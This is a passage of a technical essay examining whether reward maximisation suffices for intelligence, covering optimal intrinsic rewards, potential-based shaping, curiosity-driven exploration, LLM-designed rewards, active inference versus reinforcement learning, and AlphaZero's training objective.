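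The experimenters choose a reward function, place new learners with that function in many environments, run each learner for its full lifetime, and average their fitness. They then repeat this with the next reward function. The learners have access only to their rewards, not to their fitness.

The set $\mathcal{R}$ includes a reward function that rewards fitness directly, so by definition the best reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ does at least as well as that one. The experiments show how much better the best one does and what else it rewards.

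### Water, boxes and play

In the first of the 2009 experiments, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners differ between environments but stay the same for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

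The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method in which it keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state and corrects an entry after every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. This one won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most, and in that row it loses an extra 0.04 per step when it is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Under some other reward functions, the agent stayed free of thirst for much longer but spent so much time getting water that it ate too little.

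A perfect planner would not need this penalty, because it would work out that it has to drink in order to eat. A learner that knows nothing at first has to discover a long chain of actions, and the penalty gives it some feedback halfway along. The reward can include the value of water because water helps in every environment. Each agent still has to learn where the water is, because that varies.

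The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 rewards still encouraged opening boxes: a hungry agent lost 0.01 on a step when a box was half open and 0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward ran back and forth opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to get food when it appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

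Agents with the best food-only reward also learned a worse routine. They mostly waited by one box for it to close, but an agent gets more food by going back and forth between the boxes, because an open box takes ten steps to close on average and walking to the other box usually takes fewer.

Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated if people or animals do it for its own sake, and extrinsically motivated if they do it for some separate outcome. Opening empty boxes looks like play, a standard example of intrinsic motivation. But Singh and colleagues argue in their 2010 paper that the two kinds of motivation differ only in degree. Sex predicts reproductive success more closely than childhood play does, but it is still only a predictor, so evolution had to make both rewarding in themselves.

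A reward can also affect learning without changing what the agent should prefer. Giving 0.5 for eating and −0.01 for hunger ranks every policy in the same order as giving 0.51 and 0, because the two rewards differ by a constant. But agents given exactly 0 for hunger did very badly in the experiment with thirst, and clearly worse than agents given a slightly negative reward in the experiment with boxes. This is probably because the agent's estimates of each action's value start near zero. A small negative reward at every hungry step soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones.

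### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

The 2010 paper also describes a bird that hunts for worms in three short corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it plans with a model that has no memory of where the bird has just looked. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and a bonus of $1-1/c$ at 0.989, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

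Birds with this reward ate 409 worms on average in 10,000 steps. Birds that moved at random ate about 60, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one. Most of the last group got stuck because their model predicted food where they had found it before. The bonus for variety kept the first group moving through all three corridors.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain this as a general effect of limited agents. They argue that an agent's goals should often differ from its designer's if the agent has limited foresight, memory or ability to model the world. In one test, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no foresight, it acted at random and no reward could help it. Reaching a worm can take up to eight steps of foresight, and with eight or more, a reward only for eating was already ideal. In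 between, the bonus for variety helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two more steps of foresight would have.

A better reward doesn't always fully make up for an agent's limitations. When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, the bird with the best reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps, while a bird that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate about 115. The second bird was rewarded only for eating, and it did better because it had a better memory.

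In another of their environments, the shortest way to the food led through a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward heavily penalised being in places where the agent's model made errors, so the agent took the long way round and ate more than six times as much. This reward worked nearly as well in a different environment, where a strong wind made the direct route slow.

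Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal, because it could pursue that goal as well as possible.

### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a reward is risky because the agent may pursue it at the expense of the goal. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner gives the robot an extra 9 points whenever it enters the hall next to its dock. The robot can keep earning points by going in and out of the hall without ever docking.

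Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way of adding rewards that avoids this. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Suppose the hall has a potential of 10, everywhere else has 0, and the discount is 0.9. Entering the hall then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Leaving it on the next step costs 10, which is worth 9 when discounted by one step, so the robot gains nothing by going in and out.

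The same cancellation happens along any path. The potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state is exactly what it loses on leaving, once discounting is included, so over a whole life everything cancels except the potential of the first state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy that starts in the same place loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

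Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent can have each state's potential added to its initial estimates instead of receiving the extra rewards, and learn in the same way. Given the same experiences, the two kinds of learner make identical corrections at every step. They also behave identically under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions.

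Shaping therefore can't do what the bonus for variety did for the bird, whose limitations never went away and who needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently. An extra reward for opening boxes would also need to last through 10,000 steps without food, but the head start that shaping gives wears off as the agent learns. Shaping is the safe choice when an agent can eventually find the best policy and only needs to find it faster.

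### Curiosity and the noisy television

A designer can also choose a reward that ought to help almost anywhere, instead of searching for one. One candidate is curiosity, which programmers often implement by having the agent predict what will happen next and rewarding it for its errors. The agent then seeks out situations it can't yet predict and moves on once it can.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, with no reward except curiosity. One version scored better than random play in about three-quarters of the Atari games, although it never saw the score. In *Breakout*, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, each broken brick makes the pattern less predictable. Losing puts the bricks back in their familiar arrangement, so the agent also learned to stay alive. In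 a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

The researchers also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 for reaching the last. Agents with that reward alone never found the goal, whereas agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent could not predict which channel would come next, so the television kept producing prediction errors, and therefore reward, however much the agent watched. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually reached the goal reliably.

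*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a different measure of novelty. The agent tries to predict how a fixed, randomly generated neural network will respond to the current screen, and is rewarded for its errors. These tend to be larger for unfamiliar screens. With this bonus, an agent beat average human players at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game known for its rare rewards, without seeing any human play.

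Noise was still a problem years later. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several kinds of curiosity on a grid of 900 squares, half showing a fixed picture and half showing random noise. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed pictures. Even a perfect model would have about that much error on the noise, so the agent had learned almost nothing about the half it could have learned.

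*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. Noise gives no such reward, because predictions of it never improve. This also helps explain why the best reward in the dark room penalised errors. An agent benefits from seeking out errors it can learn from, but the agent there could not learn to tell the two dark squares apart.

### Rewards written by programs

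Trying every reward on a list is feasible for grid worlds but not for robots, so researchers now have language models propose rewards as code. The best-known example is Eureka, in which GPT-4 writes several rewards, a separate agent trains on each, and GPT-4 revises its code based on the results. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards reached human-expert level in 83% of 29 environments, including one in which a robot hand spins a pen. But each round of revision requires full training runs.

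Later systems vary what the search covers. *EvoNav* (2026) starts with a simple reward from an earlier robot navigation system, and a language model rewrites it in stages. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches over what the agent observes as well as its reward. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the reward that produces the best agents outside their training environments. In each case an outer loop chooses rewards and an inner loop trains agents on them, as in the optimal reward problem.

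In these systems, the program that proposes rewards usually doesn't itself learn. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, trained a small language model to propose better ones, using reinforcement learning. Its reward was the score of the agents that had trained on its proposals. It didn't write rewards from scratch, but combined a few signals that people had defined, such as whether the agent completed the task and how sensible its steps were early, midway and late in the attempt. The agents were also language models, and these are their success rates in per cent:

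| Reward | New kinds of household task | New kinds of science task | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 29.7 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Plain average of the signals | 30.5 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
| Found by the trained proposer | 65.0 | 30.1 | 60.5 |

The household and science tasks take place in simulated worlds described in text, and MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. The search more than doubled success on the household tasks but added only 1.4 points in mathematics, where a plain average of the signals made results worse. The comparison also somewhat favors the search because it leaves out the training needed to find the reward. The final agents trained for no longer than the others, but the researchers first had to train other agents to find the reward, in 16 rounds for the household tasks.

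Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests moving the choice of reward inside the agent. He thinks that the ability to create new objectives may be an important part of human-like intelligence. In his model, the agent chooses goals by the expression

$$U=V-\hat V$$

where $V$ is the return that it would get by pursuing a goal and $\hat V$ is the return that it currently expects. An agent that has mastered a maze expects to reach the end, so $U$ is zero and it moves on. An impossible goal also gives zero if the agent expects nothing from it. The agent is therefore drawn to goals that it can reach but doesn't yet know it can reach. It can't satisfy itself by declaring everything rewarding either, because it would come to expect those rewards.

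This still requires a reward from outside, since somebody has to choose the rule for picking goals. Gershman notes that one could describe the whole arrangement as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger state.

### Whether the search does part of the work

These results pose a difficulty for the claim that reward is enough. The agents that played with boxes were better prepared than the others because researchers had compared 54,000 reward functions. Testing each one for even a single lifetime of 10,000 steps would take 540 million steps. If an agent succeeds only after a search like that, the search seems to account for some of its intelligence.

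Silver and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, which says that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal if somebody chose it to serve that goal. They also suggest that natural selection maximised fitness, while individual brains learn by maximising an intrinsic reward that serves fitness. On this view, reward maximisation happens at two levels, and Cheng and colleagues' system does use reinforcement learning at both. But then the agent and the search together maximise the original goal. That supports the idea that maximising reward explains intelligence. It gives less support to the learning conjecture, because the agent's own trial and error was only part of the process.

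The search also adds less information than the amount of computation suggests. Picking one reward out of 54,000 takes fewer than 16 bits of information. A policy that picks one of the agent's six actions for each of the 36 squares takes about 93 bits, even if it ignores the boxes. So the agent learned most of what it needed during its own life. But the number of bits doesn't measure how hard they were to find, and people did some of the work before the search began. Sorg and colleagues included the bonus for variety because they expected it to help the bird, so the search only had to find how much weight to give the bonus.

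Silver and colleagues' main answer is that general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward, so finding a suitable one should take little searching. The evidence for this is mixed. Agents driven by curiosity learned to play games whose scores they never saw, and Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in *Breakout*. But they also suggest that game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next, which would make games unusually well suited to curious agents. The thirst penalty, by contrast, worked well only within a narrow range, and the bird hardly ate at all when given the simplest reward, 1 for each worm.

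That reward resembles the one for pebbles in the 2021 paper, and a pebble collector with the bird's memory might never leave its first beach. But a bird with a better memory did very well with the same reward, so the first bird's failure doesn't show that the reward was wrong. The agents that loitered by one box would likewise have earned more food, and therefore more reward, by going back and forth, but they failed to learn this in the time they had. Singh and colleagues say that a suitable learner with a long enough life in an unchanging environment would have learned it from a simple reward for food.

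The robustness claim is therefore much stronger for agents that maximise reward well than for weak learners, and better learners should have less need to search for a reward. The small gain in mathematics fits this, since those models could already solve many of the problems, though mathematics also differs from housework in other ways. That need may never disappear entirely, because Sutton and Javed are probably right that the world will always be far more complex than any agent in it.

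## Free-energy minimisation as a rival account

Reinforcement learning researchers who want a curious agent usually have to add a curiosity bonus to its reward. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed a theory in which perception, action and curiosity all minimise a single quantity, free energy, and reward has no special role. The theory starts from the fact that a living thing survives only while it stays within a narrow range of states, as a fish must stay in water. According to *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, organisms act to avoid improbable, or "surprising", sensations, and the average of surprise over time is entropy, a measure of disorder. Active inference is the part of the theory about how agents choose actions.

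### Surprise and free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, which gives the probability of each hidden state of the world, $P(s)$, and of each observation in that state, $P(o\mid s)$. Suppose a squirrel's model puts the probability that a fox is nearby at 0.1, and the probability that leaves rustle at 0.8 if there is a fox and 0.2 if there isn't. The overall probability of a rustle is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

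The surprise of an observation is $-\ln P(o)$, so a rustle has a surprise of 1.35 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). "Surprise" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the squirrel feels surprised.

The calculation is easy with two hidden states, but a real agent would have to add up an enormous number of them. Instead, it can hold approximate beliefs, $Q(s)$, and calculate its variational free energy:

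$$F=\sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(o,s)}=-\ln P(o)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)]$$

The first term on the right is the surprise. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the correct ones given its observations. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

If the squirrel hears the rustle and still believes that the chance of a fox is 10%, its free energy is 1.47 nats. If it raises its estimate to 31%, as probability theory requires, its free energy falls to 1.35 nats, the same as the surprise. In this theory, perception is revising beliefs to reduce free energy. Revising beliefs can't reduce free energy below the surprise, so the squirrel has to act if it wants less surprising observations in future.

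### Risk and ambiguity

An agent that is choosing what to do hasn't yet made the observations that will follow. It therefore predicts the outcomes of each plan, or sequence of actions, and chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write this quantity for a single future step, in slightly different notation, as

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\,H[P(o\mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

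Here $\pi$ is a plan, $Q(o\mid\pi)$ is the agent's predicted distribution over outcomes under that plan, and $C(o)$ is the agent's preferred distribution. Risk measures how far the predicted distribution is from the preferred one. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty, $H$, about what the agent would observe even if it knew the hidden state.

The preferred distribution $C$ encodes the agent's goals. An agent that wants food gives food a very high probability in $C$, as if it expected to be well fed and acted to make that true.

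Suppose an agent prefers food with a probability of 0.9, and there is no ambiguity. A plan that gives food half the time has a risk of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. Here are the results for three plans, with a reward of 1 for food and 0 otherwise:

| Chance of food | Risk in nats | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 1 |

The active inference agent chooses the 90% plan over certain food, whereas a reward maximiser takes the food. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to the difference between matching and maximising. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution visits states in proportion to how much it prefers the outcomes. They add that some reinforcement learning algorithms also match distributions.

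No reward for food can reproduce this choice. If the reward is $x$ for food and $y$ for no food, the 90% plan has an expected reward of $0.9x+0.1y$. That lies between $x$ and $y$, so it can't be higher than the rewards for both certain food and certain hunger. The agent prefers a gamble to either of its outcomes, which violates the independence condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

Ambiguity gives the agent a reason to be curious. Suppose the squirrel now thinks there is an even chance of a fox, and can listen from either of two places. On a quiet branch, it will hear a rustle if there is a fox and silence if there isn't. Beside a noisy stream, it will hear a rustle half the time whether or not there is a fox. The risk is zero in both places, because the squirrel expects a rustle half the time in each and has no preference between rustles and silence. But the ambiguity is zero on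 the branch and 0.69 nats beside the stream, so the squirrel chooses the branch and finds out whether there is a fox.

Expected free energy can also be written as minus the sum of two terms, information gain and extrinsic value, so an agent that minimises it tries to make both large. Information gain is the amount the agent expects to learn about hidden states. Extrinsic value is the average log probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a survey of the theory for deep learning researchers, notes that the extrinsic term can be a reward.

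### When minimising free energy maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the two theories recommend the same actions. Friston was one of the authors. They assume that the agent already knows the rewards and the probability of every transition between states, and they turn any reward $R(s)$ into preferences by setting

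$$C(s)\propto e^{\beta R(s)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. With a reward of 1 for food, a $\beta$ of 2.2 gives a preference of 0.9 for food, and a $\beta$ of 4.6 gives 0.99. If the agent can observe states directly, there is no ambiguity, and the expected free energy of a plan becomes

$$G=-\beta\times(\text{expected reward})-(\text{entropy of future states})+\text{constant}$$

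The agent therefore gets credit both for reward and for keeping its future varied. The 90% plan beat certain food because its outcome was less predictable. The credit for variety matters less as $\beta$ grows. Among the three plans, certain food becomes best once the agent's preference for food exceeds about 0.96.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent chooses the one with the most varied future states, which they call keeping its options open.

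But an agent can sometimes do better by choosing each move after seeing the result of the last one than by following the best fixed plan. Suppose a squirrel has two moves in which to get a nut. Going left takes it at random to one of two hollow trees. The nut is in the upper hole in one tree and in the lower hole in the other. Going right gets it a nut 80% of the time, whatever it does next. A squirrel that goes left, looks at the tree and then picks a hole always gets the nut. But a plan fixed in advance, such as "left, then the upper hole", works only half the time. The standard version of active inference scores fixed plans like these, so a squirrel that used it would go right.

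Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard version is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. A newer version, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. At very large $\beta$, it coincides with backward induction, a method that finds the best last move in every situation, then the best move before that, and so on back to the present. It therefore maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The result extends to agents that can't observe states directly, provided their beliefs are exactly right. However, Da Costa and colleagues note that the practical version of sophisticated inference only approximates those beliefs.

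For an agent with one overriding goal, active inference and reward maximisation describe much the same behaviour. They describe different behaviour when the agent's preferences are weaker, or when it values the information gained from a plan more than the reward it gives up.

### Where the curiosity comes from

Supporters of active inference consider it an advantage that curiosity follows from free energy without needing a separate bonus. They usually argue that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, and will therefore choose plans with low future free energy. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) agrees that this argument requires a definition of future free energy, but denies that expected free energy is the natural one.

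Millidge and colleagues average the unchanged formula for variational free energy over the observations that the agent predicts, and call the result the free energy of the future. This quantity penalises information gain, just as variational free energy penalises large changes of belief. Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. They conclude that curiosity is in expected free energy "by construction" and doesn't follow from minimising free energy in the future.

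They also propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predictions about both states and observations are from what it desires. In the example of the fox, assuming that the agent's beliefs are exact, the quantities in nats are:

| | Quiet branch | Noisy stream |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information gain | 0.69 | 0 |
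| Expected free energy | 0 | 0.69 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0 |

Only expected free energy favours the branch. The free energy of the future is the same in both places because the penalty for learning something on the branch exactly cancels the benefit of better predictions.

Millidge and colleagues say their replacement is just as curious as expected free energy because its formula contains the same information gain. But in this example another term in the formula, which rewards unpredictable observations, cancels the information gain. Sajid and colleagues object in a footnote that agents using the replacement would not seek information, and the table supports them in this case. However, their defence of expected free energy is that they want to model curious agents, which rather confirms Millidge and colleagues' point that the curiosity comes from the choice of formula.

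The two sides also disagree about how expected free energy relates to surprise. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states that it is an upper bound on the surprise of a future state, so reducing it would limit future surprise. Millidge and colleagues find that it is usually a lower bound on the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the agent's preferences. On the quiet branch, for instance, the expected surprise is 0.69 nats but the expected free energy is 0. The two results have different starting points, since the 2019 derivation comes from the physics of systems in a steady state. Millidge and colleagues allow that the original continuous-time theory may contain a sound basis for curiosity.

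The terminology has not settled since. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares four formulations of expected free energy and tries to unify them. One derivation requires the agent's predictions and its target to assign the same probability to each observation in a given state.

### The frozen lake

Sajid, Friston and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning on a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem. An agent starts in the corner of a nine-square grid. One of two squares contains a frisbee and the other a hole. The agent scores 100 if it reaches the frisbee within 15 steps without falling into the hole.

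The reinforcement learners were two Q-learning agents and a Bayesian agent with beliefs about how the environment worked and where the reward was. The first Q-learner acted at random 10% of the time, while the second began by acting entirely at random and gradually stopped doing so. The researchers gave the active inference agent preferences that made reaching the frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as falling in the hole. They also tested an active inference agent with no preferences. Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 200 times. In one version of the game, the frisbee and the hole swapped places five times.

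| Agent | Average score, fixed positions | Average score, changing positions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, decreasingly random | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

When the frisbee stayed in one place, active inference and Bayesian reinforcement learning did equally well. The active inference agent recovered within one episode of a swap, whereas the reinforcement learners did badly for about 40 episodes after the first swap. The Bayesian agent took longer to recover after each later swap, because it had accumulated more evidence for the old position.

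But the designers gave the active inference agent an advantage. Its model included the two possible arrangements of the frisbee and the hole, so after one fall in the hole it could infer that they had swapped. The Bayesian agent's model did not include these arrangements, so it had to unlearn what it knew. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison used simple reinforcement learners, and that a better-designed Bayesian agent might have done as well. They also found that the Bayesian and active inference agents behaved almost identically when the positions were fixed and the preferences matched the rewards. The experiment shows the value of knowing that the world can switch between two arrangements, and any agent could use that knowledge.

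The agent without preferences better illustrates what is special about active inference. It went to the frisbee or the hole equally often, which is sensible if it seeks only information, because finding either one reveals where the other is. It behaved purposefully without any reward. But once it knows everything about an unchanging lake, it has nothing left to learn, and Sajid and colleagues say that it then loses its sense of purpose.

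They also let agents learn preferences from experience, so an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it usually gets. They note that such an agent may settle into habits that look perverse to someone who cares about the score.

### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a larger test of active inference by researchers at several universities and VERSES, a company that develops the approach. Their agent, also called AXIOM, learns ten simple video games from screen pixels. It divides the picture into objects and learns a small set of ways they move, such as falling and bouncing, and how they affect one another. It then predicts the results of different action sequences and chooses a sequence by expected free energy.

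The researchers compared it with two reinforcement learning agents designed to learn from little experience. BBF learns without a model of the world, whereas DreamerV3 learns one with a neural network. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game. These are average total rewards over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
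| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

The full agent had a higher average than both rivals in six games, with very large leads in *Gold* and *Hunt*. It tied with one of them in *Aviate* and *Jump*, and had the lowest average of the three in *Cross* and *Drive*. The paper's claim that the agent did at least as well in every game is therefore overstated.

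The column without information gain matters more for the theory, because information gain distinguishes expected free energy from expected reward. Removing this term, which makes AXIOM curious, raised its average in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that curiosity sometimes led the agent into situations that were informative but bad for its score. Without curiosity, AXIOM was still ahead of both reinforcement learners in nine games, so its advantage came mostly from how it modelled the world and little from information gain. Merging similar events into general rules was an important part of that modelling. Without this merging, the average fell from 190 to 45 in *Gold* and from 206 to 48 in *Hunt*.

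The games also suited AXIOM. Its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and occasionally interact, and they designed the games to match. They list the hand-built assumptions as a limitation and leave harder games, such as *Minecraft*, for future work. They also confirmed that the reinforcement learners that seemed to do no better than chance after 10,000 steps improved with more experience.

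By contrast, Sajid and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2018), active inference agents did better in the video game *Doom* than agents that only maximised reward. The reward-maximising agents were active inference agents without the curiosity term, so the comparison tested curiosity, not reinforcement learning as a whole. Curiosity seems to help in some games and hurt in others, and researchers found the same when they added it to reward.

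### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing unexpected would happen to them? The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in a review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, concludes from this example that perception and action can't just be for reducing surprise.

The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes a predictable environment from one that a particular agent expects to be in. Natural selection has given animals prior beliefs that amount to an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar, so a dark room without food or water would soon become very surprising to them. If an agent prefers food with a probability of 0.9 and is certain that it won't eat in the room,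 staying there has a risk of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats, more than four times the risk of a plan that yields food half the time.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark. It also explains that the reply depends on preferences, because an agent without them would minimise its free energy just by having accurate beliefs about its surroundings.

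*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* discusses a different reply, that agents leave the dark room because they optimistically expect to find something useful or informative outside. The paper rejects this reply because an agent might also enter a dark room expecting to find what it prefers there, and seeking out dull surroundings is not optimistic.

The standard reply to the dark-room objection succeeds, but it relies on the contents of the animal's model as well as on free-energy minimisation. The animal leaves the dark room because its model includes the expectation that it eats and drinks, and someone has to put that expectation there. A reinforcement learning researcher would predict the same behaviour by giving the animal a reward for food and water.

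### Diverse goals and falsifiability

Silver and colleagues doubt that free energy can be directed towards a wide range of goals. They add that minimising it may miss abilities that particular goals require, such as the social skill to find a mate or the tactics to checkmate an opponent. They cite a 2010 paper by Friston, and their objection is fair when applied to an agent whose only aim is to predict its observations. On the frozen lake, for example, the agent without preferences did not favour the frisbee over the hole.

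This is not a good objection to active inference with preferences. A designer can make an agent play chess by giving it a preferred distribution in which it wins with a probability of 0.999. Da Costa and colleagues' formula turns any reward that depends on the current state into a preferred distribution. If winning requires tactics, an agent with this preference needs them as much as an agent rewarded for winning does.

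But this flexibility exposes active inference to an objection that critics also raise against reward, that it fits any behaviour. Any plan has zero risk if the preferred distribution is exactly the distribution of outcomes that the plan produces. If there is no ambiguity, expected free energy equals the risk, which can't be negative, so no other plan is better. For example, a robot that drives into a wall until its battery dies minimises expected free energy if its preferred outcome is to be against a wall with a flat battery.

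Sajid and colleagues consider it circular to explain a trip to a café by saying that coffee is rewarding. But if the trip is our only evidence, it is just as circular to say that the person expects to be a coffee drinker.

When options differ in ambiguity, however, preferences over outcomes can't explain every choice that active inference predicts. The quiet branch and the noisy stream lead to the same sounds equally often, so their risks are equal whatever the squirrel prefers to hear, but the stream has 0.69 nats more ambiguity. Active inference predicts that the squirrel will choose the branch, even if it can't use the information. A model that rewards only sounds predicts no preference, though adding a curiosity bonus to the reward would remove the difference between the two predictions. An experimenter could test this by offering animals two options that differ only in how much useless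 information they provide.

The idea of matching preferences also yields a risky prediction if researchers fix the preferences first. Suppose they infer from an animal's earlier choices that it prefers food with a probability of 0.9. They should then expect it to choose a 90% chance of a meal over a guaranteed one, if the options are otherwise identical. If it takes the guaranteed meal, they can't raise the probability to 0.99 afterwards without making the mistake of adding a reward to explain a choice.

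Theorists can also change the formula. If squirrels chose the stream as often as the branch, the free energy of the expected future would fit that result. Millidge and colleagues encourage researchers to try different objectives. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function" because it includes terms from several other theories of good decisions. This breadth is convenient for building models but makes the theory hard to refute as a whole. As a general framework, active inference is about as hard to falsify as the bare claim that behaviour maximises some reward, although a version with a fixed formula and fixed preferences is easier to refute than that claim.

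Even a successful version of the free-energy account would count mainly against the reward hypothesis, because on that account not every goal is a sum of rewards. It would count less against the claim that reward is enough for intelligence. A squirrel that prefers to be well fed needs to remember where it buried its nuts whether it maximises reward or minimises expected free energy, so either objective could be enough to produce a good memory.

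## Agents trained by reward from scratch

The learning conjecture is about what agents achieve in practice by trial and error, so the closest tests of it are agents that start with random behaviour and no human examples to copy. DeepMind built the best-known ones. All of them had help besides their reward, and how strongly they support the conjecture depends on what that help was.

### AlphaZero

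AlphaZero, the main example in the 2021 paper, learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes a position as input and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. During training, a search runs 800 simulations from each position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search hasn't yet examined much. The program then chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one.

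When the game ends, the result $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a$$

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better. The second shrinks as its move probabilities approach $\pi_a$, the share of the search that went to each move. So the network uses the reward only as something to predict, and it learns to choose moves by copying its own search. A better network then makes the search better, which gives the network better moves to copy.

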